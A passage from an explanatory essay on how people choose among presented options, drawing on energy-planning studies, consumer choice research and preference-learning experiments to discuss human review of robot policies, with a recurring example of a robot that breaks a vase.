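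The consequences shown on the screen were proxies. The measure of visual impact counted only the capacity of wind turbines, so a large solar farm had no visual impact. In the vulnerability score, the researchers gave imports a weight of 50% and divided the rest between weather, backup heat storage and the complexity of the system. A resident who minimised this score was therefore following the researchers' idea of vulnerability, which might have differed from her own.

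Some people asked for options that the sliders didn't include, such as coal, nuclear power or lower consumption. Vågerö and colleagues had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. But they say lower consumption would be an interesting addition. Giving people a set of options can therefore prompt them to point out what is missing.

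The Longyearbyen study doesn't show whether having so many options helped, because no group received a shorter list. Vågerö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Swiss electricity scenarios in which interactive tools did not necessarily improve people's understanding more than a few fixed scenarios did. All the Longyearbyen participants also started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced their final choices. The study didn't include hidden faults, so it can't show how well people detect them.

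### Simulated stakeholders in Portugal

An earlier energy study, *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024), tested a way to use people's choices to generate better options. No stakeholders took part, so the researchers simulated five preferences that they considered plausible after interviews in Portugal, including low energy imports, little use of hydrogen and no heavy concentration of wind farms in one region.

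The study began with 260 designs for Portugal's energy system, all within 10% of the lowest cost. For each preference, the program picked one of the designs that satisfied it best, as if a stakeholder had chosen it. It then compared that design with the average of all 260. If the design had much more offshore wind than average, for example, the program treated this as a preference for offshore wind and searched for more designs of that kind.

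This produced 270 new designs. Lombardi and Pfenninger scored every design on all five preferences, weighted equally. About 18% of the new designs scored within 25% of the best, compared with about 1% of the original ones. They treat this as a sign that agreement would become more likely, but say that better compromises on a computer don't guarantee agreement between people.

Fewer of the new designs suited someone who wanted little new infrastructure, because the search pushed particular technologies to extremes, which tended to produce more construction. The new set also appeared less diverse overall because it focused on features that the simulated stakeholders seemed to want. This focus is useful if their choices reflect everything they care about. But if a robot's owner hasn't yet noticed the vase, the same kind of focus could remove the option that would have drawn her attention to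 it.

### How the menu itself affects a choice

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how people's choices depend on which options are available and how those options are presented. Most of this work concerns consumer products, which are simpler than policies, and a bad choice among them usually does little harm.

Seeing options together can change how people value them. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. People can judge a torn cover on its own, but it is hard for them to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison.

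This suggests that showing policies side by side should help most with qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as how close a robot usually comes to people. A broken vase is more like the torn cover, because the owner may see that it is bad without a comparison, as long as she looks at it. A comparison could even shift her attention from the vase to delivery times.

In *Choosing One at a Time?* (Basu and Savani, 2017), people were more likely to pick the best option when they saw all the options at once than when they saw them one at a time. This result applies when one option is objectively best and the information needed to identify it is shown. It probably transfers better to a table of policies than to five videos playing at the same time, since nobody can watch all five closely.

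An option that nobody wants can affect the choice between the others. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the existing options but not clearly worse than the other. More people then chose the option that was clearly better than the decoy. Suppose the owner is choosing between A and C. A third policy that breaks the vase and takes 11 seconds is worse than C but faster than A, so adding it might make C look more attractive.

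Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that this effect was much less reliable when people saw pictures or experienced the options instead of reading numbers. Decoys may therefore matter more in a table of returns and delivery times than in a set of clips. A diversity method should make near-copies of C less common, as long as its measure rates them as similar to C.

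The best-known study of choice overload is *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), by Iyengar and Lepper. Shoppers at a tasting table saw either 6 or 24 kinds of jam. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Later experiments often found no such effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely between studies.

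In another meta-analysis, *Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) looked for the causes of this variation. They found that larger sets caused more trouble when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted. The person's goal, such as browsing or buying, also mattered. Someone reviewing policies is likely to face complex options and a difficult decision, and may not yet know what they want, so the average of almost zero is not very reassuring for large menus of policies. But these experiments measured outcomes such as purchases, satisfaction and regret, so they don't show how many policies people can review before they start to miss faults.

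### People disagree about what is unacceptable

Reviewers who see the same behaviour may disagree about whether it is a fault. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) asked ten people to compare pairs of simulated car trips. Each person answered 150 questions. The program described each trip by four features, which measured whether the car stayed in its lane, its speed, its heading and how well it avoided collisions.

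From the answers, the program estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. It assumed that the probability of preferring trip A to trip B was

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ_A − φ_B)))

where φ_A and φ_B list the features of the two trips and w is the person's list of weights. Suppose someone's weights subtract 2 points for a collision and 3 for leaving the road. If two trips are otherwise the same, this person prefers the collision with a probability of 0.73. With the penalties reversed, the probability is 0.27. Because the model allows for inconsistent answers, a single answer reveals little, and the program has to ask many questions.

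Eight of the ten people had similar preferences, which matched ordinary driving. One of the other two preferred collisions to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought they could be acceptable if the car kept up its speed. The program was less certain about these two people's weights.

If the simulator had shown more clearly that the cars touched, the person who saw near misses might have answered differently, but the person who really thought that leaving the road was worse would not have. Both were judging simple drawings of cars in collisions that hurt nobody, so their answers may not show what they would accept on a real road.

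In a second task, a robot tossed a ball towards a green basket and a red one, and the same ten people disagreed more. Three preferred the red basket. Some who preferred the green basket thought the red one was better than a miss. Others preferred a long throw that missed both, because it was at least an attempt at the green basket. Another group had much less certain preferences because they weren't sure how to judge a ball that landed between the baskets.

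Experts also disagree. In the last of Layton and colleagues' flight problems, a northern route around a storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was moving slowly in that direction. Seventeen pilots went north, ten took the more cautious southern route, and three kept to the original one. The researchers considered all these plans acceptable.

Whether a policy is acceptable depends on who is responsible for it, so the choice of reviewer can matter as much as the choice of policies to offer. Two of the ten people in the driving study were willing to accept some collisions. If a company with similar staff picked one person at random to approve a driving policy, it would have a 20% chance of picking someone with that view.
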